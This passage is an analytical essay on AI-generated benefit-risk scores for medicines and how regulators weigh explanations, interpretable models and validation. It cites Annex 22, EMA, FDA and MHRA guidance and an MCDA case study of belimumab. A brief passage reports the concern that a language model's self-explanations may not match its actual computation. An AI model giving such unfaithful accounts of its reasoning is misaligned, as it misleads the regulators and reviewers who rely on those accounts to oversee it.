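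The researchers could also use many explanations together to find faults in the data. For a model that predicted how long operations would take, they divided the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the inputs. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the records. The overall error showed nothing unusual, but the share attributed to one of those rooms changed at the point of the swap. It also found a real, previously unknown fault in the hospital's records. The technique needs the right answer for every case, though. The hospital had recorded how long each operation took, but there is no equivalent measurement of a benefit-risk balance.

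A global ranking may even give zero to an input that the model uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model whose SHAP values for one input were zero at every point in the data, although its output depended on that input. This is possible because the marginal approach runs the model on combinations that never occur, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on real cases. The team proved that shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values prevents the problem. If an input's average is then small, dropping that input has little effect. A low place in an ordinary SHAP ranking isn't enough to assure an assessor that a model ignores company size.

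### The data and the weights

None of these methods checks the numbers that go into the model. Suppose again that the software misreads a serious-harm rate of 6% as 3%. The serious-harm value becomes 0.70, the deduction no longer applies, and the new drug scores 0.73. Against the comparator, the attributions are +0.15 for efficacy, 0 for serious harm and −0.02 for tolerability. They add up correctly to 0.13 and describe exactly what the model computed, but they don't show the extra serious harm because the misread rate left it out of the data.

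The explanation can also fail to show that evidence is weak. The model processes a value of 0.40 the same way whether it comes from a large randomised trial or a small study that stopped early, unless the developer has made the quality of the evidence an input. Missing information, the most common uncertainty in the cancer reports that Zafiropoulos and colleagues examined, doesn't appear in the explanation at all, because an attribution can only divide up the effects of inputs the model received, and a study that nobody ran supplies none.

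The explanation also cannot show whether the weights are right. In the additive score, moving 0.1 of the weight from efficacy to serious harm changes the attributions to +0.12, −0.12 and −0.02, which puts the comparator ahead by 0.02. An assessor can learn from either set of figures how much serious harm counted, but not how much it should have counted. Nor can the explanation show whether the learned deduction is right. Interaction values or a well-chosen counterfactual might reveal the deduction to an assessor, who would then have to decide whether a drug that is both risky and hard to tolerate should lose a further 0.10. The model learned that figure from past approvals, and the regulators' reasons for those approvals are in their assessment reports.

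## The case for requiring explanations

Suppose a regulator rejects the new drug in the running example because the model trained on past approvals scores it at 0.54 and the comparator at 0.60. If the sponsor asks why and the assessor can only answer that the model produced those numbers, the sponsor has nothing to dispute or correct. People who want every model output to come with an explanation think a regulator should never be in this position.

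### Reasons that others can examine

The principle in Hillege's slides, that a fair regulator owes the public its reasons, comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels, who calls it "accountability for reasonableness". It requires "publicity about the reasons and rationales that play a part in decisions". A score of 0.54 alone gives sponsors, patients and courts no reasons to examine. A sponsor needs to know which finding counted against its drug before it can correct an error or plan another trial. Patients who would have accepted the risk can ask why the regulator would not. Courts need reasons because EU law obliges EU institutions to state the grounds for their decisions, and a US court can set aside an agency decision that it finds arbitrary.

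An assessor might try to avoid the problem by treating the score as advice and writing the reasons from the trial data alone. Supporters of explanations can reply that a score that tipped the decision did "play a part" in it, so the published reasons are incomplete. This reply is weaker when the score only prompts the assessor to recheck the evidence. If a low score leads the assessor to re-examine the harm data and find a problem, the harm data are the reason, and the score needs no more explaining than a colleague's hunch would.

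Explanations also matter for responsibility. In slides on the EMA's AI policy, Westman of the Swedish Medical Products Agency warns of "imitation of work" by language models, and advises against using them for tasks where the output only stands in for something of value, such as an assessment. In manufacturing, the FDA already holds companies responsible for work they delegate to a model. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes an April 2026 warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. An assessor who signs a benefit-risk assessment is similarly responsible for it, and it's hard to take responsibility for a score one can't explain.

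### Right for the wrong reasons

Explanations can also reveal when a model reaches correct answers for bad reasons, as LIME did with a classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a drug manufacturer's tool that read reports of deviations (departures from the approved manufacturing process) and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable on its own. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low risk, though some should have been high risk. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words from that data, such as "sterile", the model rated the deviation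 low or, at most, medium.

The case shows how easily sensible reviewers can miss a bad model, but it's weaker evidence that explanations would have prevented this. The team found the fault by comparing several months of results. A feature attribution at the sterile site would probably have highlighted "sterile", which any reviewer there would have thought a sensible word to rely on. At the packaging site, LIME could not have identified the missing word, because it works by deleting words that are in the text. A counterfactual explanation might have done better, since adding "sterile" to a report and rerunning the tool would probably have raised the rating.

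### Draft Annex 22

The European Union has drafted a rule that would make checks of this kind routine in drug factories. *Annex 22*, published for consultation in July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. EMA inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between manufacturing inspectorates. The annex covers the manufacture of medicines and their active substances, for example a model that accepts or rejects finished products. It does not cover decisions about whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, but it shows how regulators turn a general wish for explanations into requirements an inspector can check.

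Section 8.1 covers the testing of models in critical uses, which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The system should "capture and record the features in the test data" that contributed to each result, such as the rejection of a product. "Where applicable", manufacturers should highlight the key factors using feature attribution, such as SHAP values or LIME, or visual tools like heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model most. Under section 8.2, a review of the features should be "part of the process for approval of test results", to ensure that the model decides on "relevant and appropriate features". The review should take account of risk.

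A model might inspect photographs of vials and correctly reject 99% of the cracked ones. If heat maps show that it responds to a reflection on the conveyor belt and ignores the glass, the reviewer has a reason to withhold approval despite that result. The maps would supplement the test result, which the manufacturer needs anyway. Elsewhere, the draft says a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces.

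The two sections require a record of features during testing, but no explanation of each decision once the model is in use. They don't mention baselines or background data, so two manufacturers could both comply while reporting different attributions for the same model. The draft also gives no guidance on how a reviewer should judge whether a feature is relevant.

Much of the debate since then has been about another part of the draft, which says that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical GMP applications. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of an industry meeting published by the EMA (2026). Some respondents wanted the agency to allow such models. Experts presented evidence at an open EMA session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July. The questions to experts on the EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*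 workshop page cover models that adapt or give variable outputs, guardrails to contain their errors, and human oversight, but not feature attribution. Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors group, had told Cell & Gene (2026) in May that the drafters would consider judging a model by its impact on the product instead of by its type.

The EMA expects a report from the workshop. In February it hoped to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI put publication in early 2027. In late November the annex was still unfinished, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*. Sections 8.1 and 8.2 are therefore still proposals. If the drafters allow language models, they will also have to decide how those sections apply to a model that writes its own explanations.

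### The EMA on black-box models

For benefit-risk scores, the more relevant text is the EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle*, which the agency's committees adopted in final form in September 2024. It sets out the EMA's current thinking on AI, from drug discovery to monitoring after approval. The paper advises companies to contact regulators early about any system that might affect a medicine's benefit-risk balance. That would clearly include a sponsor's AI-generated benefit-risk score, although the paper doesn't mention such scores.

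The EMA prefers transparent models, and its reasons include "procedural fairness" and "accountability", which are close to Daniels's principle. It may accept a black box, a model whose inner workings give little insight, if the developer shows that transparent models perform unsatisfactorily or aren't robust enough. The developer should then supply a general rationale for the model, details of its architecture and training, test results, and a plan for managing the risks of not being able to see inside it. "Whenever possible", the developer should also provide explanations, such as SHAP or LIME analyses, for the model as a whole and for individual outputs during use. This goes further than draft Annex 22, which asks for a record of the features only during testing.

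It's hard to see how a sponsor could meet the EMA's condition for a complete benefit-risk score. To show that an additive formula performs worse than a neural network, the sponsor would need correct scores to compare both with, which nobody has. Past regulatory decisions are a poor substitute because they include regulators' mistakes. The condition makes more sense for a model that estimates one input to the score, such as long-term survival, because the sponsor can eventually compare the estimates with what happened to patients.

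The paper's glossary defines explainability as the property of providing "often indirect" forms of explanation, and reserves "interpretability" for being able to trace a system's exact behaviour. The EMA therefore does not treat a SHAP analysis as equivalent to a transparent model. It also wants developers to test opaque models intended for high-impact uses on newly collected data, whether or not they provide an explanation.

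### What device regulators and payers ask for

Neither EU text says much about what different readers need from an explanation. That question has had more attention in medical devices, where the user is often a doctor with a patient waiting. On 18 March 2025, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held an online workshop on it as part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies examine real AI products together. Experts came from the MHRA, the National Health Service, industry, universities and NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to use. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports their views and notes that these are not formal policy.

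The participants agreed that explanations should differ by audience. Doctors need to know why a model gave its answer for one patient, while regulators benefit more from knowing how it behaves across all cases. The group recommended that the MHRA consider separate explainability criteria for each kind of user. It also suggested a standard template for explainability statements, which are written summaries of how a system reaches its outputs. Finally, it called for developers to test explanations with the people who will use them. The full list of recommendations is in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

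Participants applied these ideas to OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts information from the patient's records, and another matches that information to treatments using clinical guidelines and trials. The group wanted the system's explanations to show which data were missing as well as which it had used. Medicines assessors would benefit from the same rule, since a feature attribution can't show missing information.

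Workshop participants were critical of SHAP and LIME, pointing out that both methods rely on models that themselves need explaining. Earlier MHRA work had found that explanation methods often "do not truly open the black box" and add another layer for people to interpret. The group suggested checking an explanation by comparing the results of several methods, or by asking whether experienced clinicians find it plausible. An assessor who relied on the second check might reject a faithful explanation because it revealed an absurd model.

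Some of the bodies that decide or advise on what a health system pays for also require explanations. Farah, Murris and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies*, reviewed guidelines from eight countries on assessing medical devices that use AI. France's Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) has 42 criteria for such devices, covering their purpose, data, model and functional characteristics. The functional characteristics include performance, explainability and interpretability. A company seeking reimbursement has to say which parameters influence the device's decisions and how it identified them. The requirement to explain the method, which draft Annex 22 lacks, is useful because the answer could reveal the choice of baseline. Finland's framework covers whether staff can understand the AI's operating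 logic and where its conclusions come from.

Farah and colleagues found that none of the guidelines gave a method for measuring explainability or interpretability. A company can therefore submit an explanation, and an assessor can confirm that it is there, without either establishing that it is any good. The review still argues that explanations matter most when a device poses high risks to patients or its clinical performance is unproven. Both conditions apply to benefit-risk scores, which is a reason to require explanations for them despite the lack of a way to measure quality.

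### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but this duty probably doesn't cover a benefit-risk score for a medicines regulator. A system can be high-risk because of its field of use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples, and the evaluation of medicines isn't on the Act's list. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, which include those on medical devices but not those on medicines.

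The high-risk duties aren't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. At the June meeting, the EMA's data group asked the European Commission to report on any implications of the amended Act for medicines regulation.

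Other transparency duties in the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. The Commission's guidelines on these duties are not specific to healthcare, but RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* notes that companies whose health products contain AI may have to comply. If a sponsor's scoring tool had a chat window, the developer might have to tell the assessor that a machine was answering, but that disclosure would not explain why the drug scored 0.54.

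A proposed European Biotech Act could matter more because, according to the EMA's February notes, it would oblige the agency to write guidance on AI for several stages of a medicine's life, including the procedures for authorising it. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it in June 2026.

### When the explanation is wrong

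The main objection to all these requirements is that they work only if the explanation is faithful and the reader can use it. Under section 8.2 of draft Annex 22, a reviewer judges whether the features in a list are relevant, but can't tell from the list whether the model relied on them. If a scoring model used company size but the attribution gave it a value of zero, as can happen with SHAP, the reviewer would approve the model based on a list that left out its worst fault.

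Drapeau makes this objection about language models in particular. Drapeau thinks SHAP and LIME can be informative for simpler models, but a language model asked to explain itself just produces more output, which may not describe the computation behind its answer. A plausible explanation can then be worse than none if it gives a regulator confidence that the evidence doesn't support. With no explanation, the regulator would at least know that the reasons were missing.

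Defenders of the requirement can reply that even an explanation that is a poor guide to the model gives an assessor a specific prediction to test, which the bare score doesn't. In the running example, the attribution suggests that matching the comparator on tolerability would raise the score by 0.07, but the actual increase is 0.12. An assessor who noticed the gap would know that the explanation had left something out, and a few more runs would uncover the deduction for drugs that are both risky and hard to tolerate.

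This reply depends on which explanation the sponsor provides. With the typical older drug as the baseline, tolerability has an attribution of zero and serious harm has −0.19. An assessor who checked the serious-harm attribution by raising that value to the older drug's 0.70 would get a score of 0.73, as the attribution predicts. Having confirmed the explanation, the assessor would have little reason to test tolerability, even though the model's rule also depends on it. Explanations are therefore more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. An assessor should investigate if an explanation attributes part of the score to company size, but the model could still be relying on something else when the explanation lists only sensible medical factors.

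The assessor also has to be able to run the model, and a SHAP chart in a sponsor's application doesn't make that possible. For high-impact models used in clinical trials, the EMA says it may request the full architecture, development logs, training data and a description of the data processing, unless it has already qualified the method for that use. It does not say that assessors should be able to change an input and see how the output changes.

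## The case for scores that need no separate explanation

A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can leave out something the model uses, such as company size or a rule about tolerability. An assessor who can read the model doesn't have to depend on a separate explanation. For this reason, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions with serious consequences should use interpretable models.

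Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, it could replace the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

An imitation can even match the original model's outputs while using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model used race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of using race too. But Rudin points out that COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

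The argument has less force against explanations that don't imitate the model. In the running example, "raising tolerability to 0.65 would bring the score to 0.65" is a true statement about the learned model, not a copy of it. Rudin answers that such statements leave out too much. Suppose an assessor hears of a new case of liver failure and wants to adjust the score. A table of weights shows whether the score already counts liver damage, and how heavily, but the statement about tolerability doesn't.

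Rudin suggested a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The EMA's condition for accepting black boxes is close to the stronger rule. The effect of either rule would depend on how often interpretable models perform as well as black boxes.

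### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm could.

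Many later comparisons use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a curve for each input and tables for a few pairs of inputs, then sums their values. In the running example, one of those tables could contain the learned deduction of 0.10, where an assessor could find it. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven generalised additive models, the family that includes EBMs, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

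Medical studies mostly find that interpretable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models trained to identify past heart attacks among 442,067 survey respondents. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an interpretable model, reached 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026), which used 387,407 emergency visits, reports 0.817 for the EBM and 0.821 for an opaque model, a small but statistically significant difference. *Investigating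 the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Johansson and colleagues, 2025) also reports a limited loss of predictive performance, on 16 tasks closer to drug development.

These results depend on choosing the right interpretable model. Logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, scored only 0.742 on the emergency visits. In *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness*, it scored 0.931, close to the best opaque model's 0.938, but a single decision tree scored only 0.810. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found no stable ranking for predicting categories. A sponsor should therefore try several interpretable models before arguing that they aren't good enough.

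The interpretable models that perform as well as black-box models are also harder to read than simpler scores. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) for emergency visits has a curve for every input and up to ten tables for pairs of inputs. An assessor can inspect each curve and table, but following the whole calculation for one patient is much harder than checking a sum of three terms.

On general-purpose data, the performance gap between EBMs and the best models is larger and has grown. TabArena, a public benchmark, gives each method an Elo rating, a chess system based on head-to-head results. In *TabArena* (2025), the best EBM had a rating of 1,292 and the leader 1,569. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a newer leaderboard, where the ratings are 1,254 and 1,957. The new leader is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables so that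 it can make predictions from a new one without retraining.

Elo counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so the leaderboard also estimates how much of each method's error the best method on the same dataset would have avoided. The average is 21% for the best EBM, about 17% for well-tuned boosted trees (a common opaque method) and 4% for the top-ranked method. Avoiding 21% of the error would raise an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.92. The 51 datasets aren't specifically medical, but the older foundation models that tied with the EBM in the heart-attack study also have ratings close to the EBM's on this leaderboard. Rudin's claim has held up well against the opaque models of its time, but much less well against the newest ones.

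This matters for a benefit-risk score only where a model estimates something people can check later, such as survival, because the overall balance has no correct score to test it against.

### How MCDA builds a score

In MCDA, people make the judgements one at a time and the formula only adds them up, so the calculation is also the explanation. Angelis and Phillips (2020), in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, describe a model that four assessors and a pharmacist built in one day in 2011, at a meeting run by one of the paper's authors. EMA regulators were struggling to agree on belimumab, the first new lupus drug in 56 years. They thought its benefits were modest and disagreed about its safety. The group compared two doses, 10 mg and 1 mg, with a placebo.

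The group first chose six favourable effects and three unfavourable ones as criteria. Someone noticed that patients who improved by more than 6 points on an index of disease activity were counted twice, because one criterion covered improvements of at least 4 points and another covered improvements of more than 6. The group narrowed the first criterion to improvements of 4 to 6 points.

The criteria also have to be independent, meaning that the value of improving on one doesn't depend on the results for the others. The learned deduction in the running example breaks this condition because it gives tolerability more weight when serious harm is common. Assessors who agreed with that rule couldn't express it in a plain sum. They would have to merge the two criteria or add a term for the combination.

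Next, the group converted the trial results into values with a value function for each criterion. In the basic example the functions are straight lines, so each extra percentage point of response is worth the same. The belimumab group used straight lines for every measured effect except disease flares. They drew a curve for flares because they thought a second flare in a year was worse for a patient than the first. They set the values for possible serious harms that the trials had not measured by direct judgement.

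The weights came from a method called swing weighting. For the basic example, an analyst would ask assessors to imagine a drug with the worst result on every scale: only 20% of patients respond, 10% suffer serious harm, and tolerability is at its lowest. The assessors would then choose the one criterion they would most want to move from worst to best. If they choose efficacy, raising the response rate from 20% to 70% gets 100 points, and they score the other improvements relative to that. Suppose they give 60 points to cutting serious harm from 10% to zero and 40 to the full improvement in tolerability. The total is then 200, and dividing each figure by 200 gives the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

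Angelis and Phillips stress that a weight measures how much the difference between the two ends of a criterion's scale matters, not how important the criterion is in general. Death matters more than itching, but if the death rates on the scale run only from 1.0% to 1.1%, that difference might deserve less weight than a large difference in itching. The facilitator asked the belimumab group how big each difference was and "how much do you care about that difference?", then checked the answers against one another. For example, flares had a weight of 39.1 out of 100 and potential serious harms had 16.0, so the group had to agree that the difference in flares mattered a little more than twice as much. Participants usually revised their first answers after such checks.

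### How far the weights can move

The last step, sensitivity analysis, shows whether a disagreement about the inputs would change the result. Suppose an assessor thinks that 0.3 is too low a weight for serious harm in the basic example. If the new weight is *w*, the other two criteria share the remaining 1 − *w* in their original ratio of 5 to 2. The new drug's value is 0.30 higher than the comparator's on efficacy, 0.30 lower on serious harm and 0.10 lower on tolerability, so its lead is:

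(1 − *w*) × (5/7 × 0.30 − 2/7 × 0.10) − 0.30 × *w* ≈ 0.186 − 0.486 × *w*

The lead reaches zero when *w* is about 0.38.

| Weight on serious harm | Weight on efficacy | Weight on tolerability | New drug | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

An assessor can turn this threshold into a clinical question: how many responses is it worth giving up to avoid one serious harm? For every 100 patients, the new drug produces 15 more responses than the comparator and 3 more cases of serious harm. Under the original weights, its poorer tolerability offsets 2 of those responses, leaving 13 to weigh against the 3 serious harms. The new drug therefore leads if avoiding one serious harm is worth less than about 4.3 responses. Under the original weights, it is worth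 3. An assessor who values it at 5 should prefer the comparator.

A bar chart of the attributions (+0.15 for efficacy, −0.09 for serious harm and −0.02 for tolerability) assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't directly show whether changing a disputed weight would change the result. An assessor can work this out from the bars only if the score is a simple sum. In that case, the lead would disappear if serious harm counted 1.44 times as much (0.13 divided by 0.09). But the learned model has no single weight on serious harm to change, and its attributions don't show what would happen if regulators gave harm more weight.

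Analysts need to test each weight separately. The comparator also scores higher than the new drug if the weight on efficacy falls below about 0.42, or if the weight on tolerability rises above about 0.43. Some analysts simply report that a ranking stays the same when weights change by 20%, as in *Benefit-risk evaluation of Fuzheng Yiliu Decoction combined with chemotherapy*. In the basic example, the new drug still scores higher after a 20% increase in the weight on serious harm, to 0.36, but not after a 20% cut in the weight on efficacy, to 0.40.

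Publishing the weight at which a result changes lets readers apply their own values. In *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine*, an MCDA of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis, benefits had 60% of the weight, and the result changed when that weight fell below 40%. The analysts took this as evidence of stability, but a reader who would give benefits 35% has reason to reject the conclusion.

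Small changes in the weights changed which option ranked first for belimumab. The 1 mg dose scored 42, the placebo 40 and the 10 mg dose 38. Slightly more weight on allergic reactions put the placebo first, and slightly less weight on potential serious harms put the 10 mg dose first. These potential harms included tumours and effects on pregnancy, and according to Angelis and Phillips none had occurred in the trials. When the group set their weight to zero, the 10 mg dose led the 1 mg dose by 46 to 33, and the regulators agreed that its benefits outweighed its risks. The EMA's committee, which had not seen the model, recommended approval three months later.

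That change deserves criticism. The regulators meant that they had seen no sign of the harm, but a zero weight means that the harm wouldn't matter if it happened, and a trial can easily miss a rare harm. They could have kept the weight and revised the values. Still, anyone who reads the model can see which judgement decided the result and can restore the weight of 16.0.

### Adding numbers to the FDA's framework

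Angelis and Phillips want the FDA to add quantitative models to its framework for use in difficult cases. They think prose is enough for a drug with one or two benefits and minor side effects, and that an effects table helps when there are more effects. They consider a full model worthwhile when there are many effects or assessors disagree about trade-offs. In the EMA's field tests, four to six experts needed about six hours for each drug. Sponsors could submit their own models, which FDA staff would check the way they already check statistics.

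Their main reason is that people are bad at combining many pieces of information in their heads. They cite research begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found in the 1950s that simple additive formulas predicted patients' behaviour better than clinicians did. By 1996 there were 136 such comparisons, and only about 5% favoured the clinicians. Researchers in those studies, however, could check the predictions against what patients went on to do. The studies support using a formula to combine judgements, but can't show that MCDA leads to better approvals.

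The FDA has kept to prose because the judgement is subjective and some uncertainties don't fit a formula. In its plan for 2018 to 2022, it promised to keep exploring quantitative methods, but only within the qualitative framework. Angelis and Phillips agree that the judgement is subjective, but reply that MCDA doesn't replace it and that numbers make people's judgements easier to compare. This answers the point about subjectivity well, but the point about uncertainty less well. Analysts can test both ends of a confidence interval in a model, but Angelis and Phillips accept that a model can't make up for a missing control group.

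In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) reports that the FDA itself has used MCDA to help decide whether to approve ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, for preventing first heart attacks in people with coronary artery disease. Experts weighed six outcomes, including heart attacks and fatal bleeding, and the FDA approved the use. Phillips co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent endorsements of the method.

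### False precision, missed errors and opaque inputs

A score of 0.64 can look more exact than the judgements behind it. The weights depend on whom the analyst asks and how. For *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, 22 professionals in South Korea set the weights. Six worked for companies involved with the vaccines, and another six were investigators in COVID-19 trials. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a study in which 25 Russian decision-makers rated criteria both independently and by swing weighting, and the two methods produced different rankings.

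Supporters can reply that prose hides the same vagueness. If two assessors both write that serious harm is "a major concern", one may have a weight of 0.3 in mind and the other 0.5, and nobody will notice. At AstraZeneca, Sullivan and colleagues found that staff had the most difficulty with attaching numbers to relative importance, perhaps because doing so exposes such differences.

This reply assumes that each weight reflects only how much the criterion matters. Angelis and Phillips report that experts are often happy to deal with poor data by giving the criterion less weight. In a safety assessment this is dangerous, because a harm that the sponsor barely studied would then count for less than one it had studied well. A reader who sees a weight of 0.1 also can't tell whether the experts thought the harm was minor or the data were poor. Analysts could prevent both problems by using the weight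 only for importance and giving a range for the uncertain result.

Transparency doesn't guarantee that people will notice mistakes, either. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, acknowledges that experiments on people using transparent models have produced "sometimes nonintuitive results". In the heart-attack study, every model, including the EBM, reached an AUROC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues then removed two inputs that gave away much of the answer, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, and each model's AUROC fell by about 0.05. Both inputs would have been visible in the EBM, but researchers had been reporting 0.89 for similar models for years. The best defence of transparency is that a published calculation gives more people the chance to catch a mistake. If one assessor overlooks a miscopied harm rate, the sponsor or a patient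 group may still find it.

The hardest objection is that the score's inputs may themselves come from an opaque model. For example, a neural network might have estimated the 6% rate of serious harm for patients older than those in the trial. The assessor could see how the formula used that estimate, but not how the network reached it. Rudin would use an interpretable model for the estimate as well, which may mean accepting some loss of accuracy. If the sponsor keeps the neural network, the assessor can at least use the additive score to work out how accurate the estimate has to be. The new drug loses its lead if its true rate of serious harm is above about 7.3%, so the assessor needs evidence that the network's estimate is at most about 1.3 percentage points too low.

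## The case for relying on tested performance

An explanation of how the network works would do little to help an assessor judge whether its estimate of 6% could really be 7.3%. Comparing the network's earlier estimates with what happened to the patients would help more. Some researchers think that people can rely on medical models in general without knowing how they work, as long as each model is used for a purpose for which it has done well in rigorous tests.

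### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam gave the best-known statement of this view in a 2021 *Lancet Digital Health* article on the "false hope" of current approaches to explainable AI in health care. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls it the Validation View. It rests on a comparison with medicines whose mechanism is unknown. If randomised trials are enough to justify prescribing those medicines, equally rigorous tests should be enough to justify using a model.

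Ghassemi and colleagues want "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately. A model that predicts side effects accurately could still fail this standard if doctors who used it treated their patients no better. Nobody is likely to run the trial that would test a benefit-risk score this way, which would give the score to some assessors but not others and then track patients' health for years.

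London made a similar case in 2019. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) quotes London's remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine", though the paper itself argues that fair procedure demands explanations. London also held that rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain the results. On this argument, a convincing explanation of why a model scored a drug 0.54 is like a convincing theory of why the drug should work. Regulators don't approve drugs on theory alone, so it would be odd for them to accept a model on an explanation alone.

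Supporters of testing also doubt that explanations tell people much. A heat map of a lung scan shows which area influenced the model, but not which feature of that area mattered. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that doctors will probably assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves. An assessor who sees an attribution of −0.14 for serious harm could likewise assume that the model responded to the severity of the injuries when it responded only to their number. Babic and colleagues, also writing in 2021, said that post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros ‘not what they appear’*.

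Developers can still use explanations to find faults while building a model. The objection is to using an explanation to justify an individual output.

### How far the comparison holds

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), which reviews the arguments on both sides, includes the rebuttal that a drug's measured effect often carries over from the trial to ordinary care, while a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The second hospital might use different scanners or record symptoms differently. A scoring model tested on cancer drugs could similarly fail on its first gene therapy, because its test data included nothing like one.

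Supporters of testing can reasonably answer this by testing more widely and limiting the claim. Regulators already approve drugs for stated uses, and evidence that a drug works in adults with one disease doesn't establish that it works in children with another. A model's context of use can in the same way limit what its test results support.

Holm's objection is harder to answer with more testing. The choice of treatment depends on what will probably happen and on what matters to the patient, so even a perfectly accurate prediction can't settle it. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her that the model is accurate, but not why it ranked this treatment above the others, which she needs to know to weigh the recommendation against her own priorities. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for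 some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together.

A regulator's decisions depend on values, even though it doesn't meet each patient. It also has to answer to the public, and Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that opacity undermines an authority's legitimacy no matter how accurate its system is.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's approach to AI in drug applications is close to the Validation View. Its draft guidance for sponsors, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), defines a model's credibility as "trust, established through the collection of credibility evidence", in its performance for a particular context of use. The draft covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. This would apparently include a model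 that calculated a benefit-risk score, though the FDA doesn't mention such scores. The draft excludes drug discovery and tools that only save time, such as help with drafting an application, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It therefore wouldn't cover a language model that tidied the prose of a benefit-risk section.

The FDA recommends seven steps:

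1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, with more demanding checks for higher risk.
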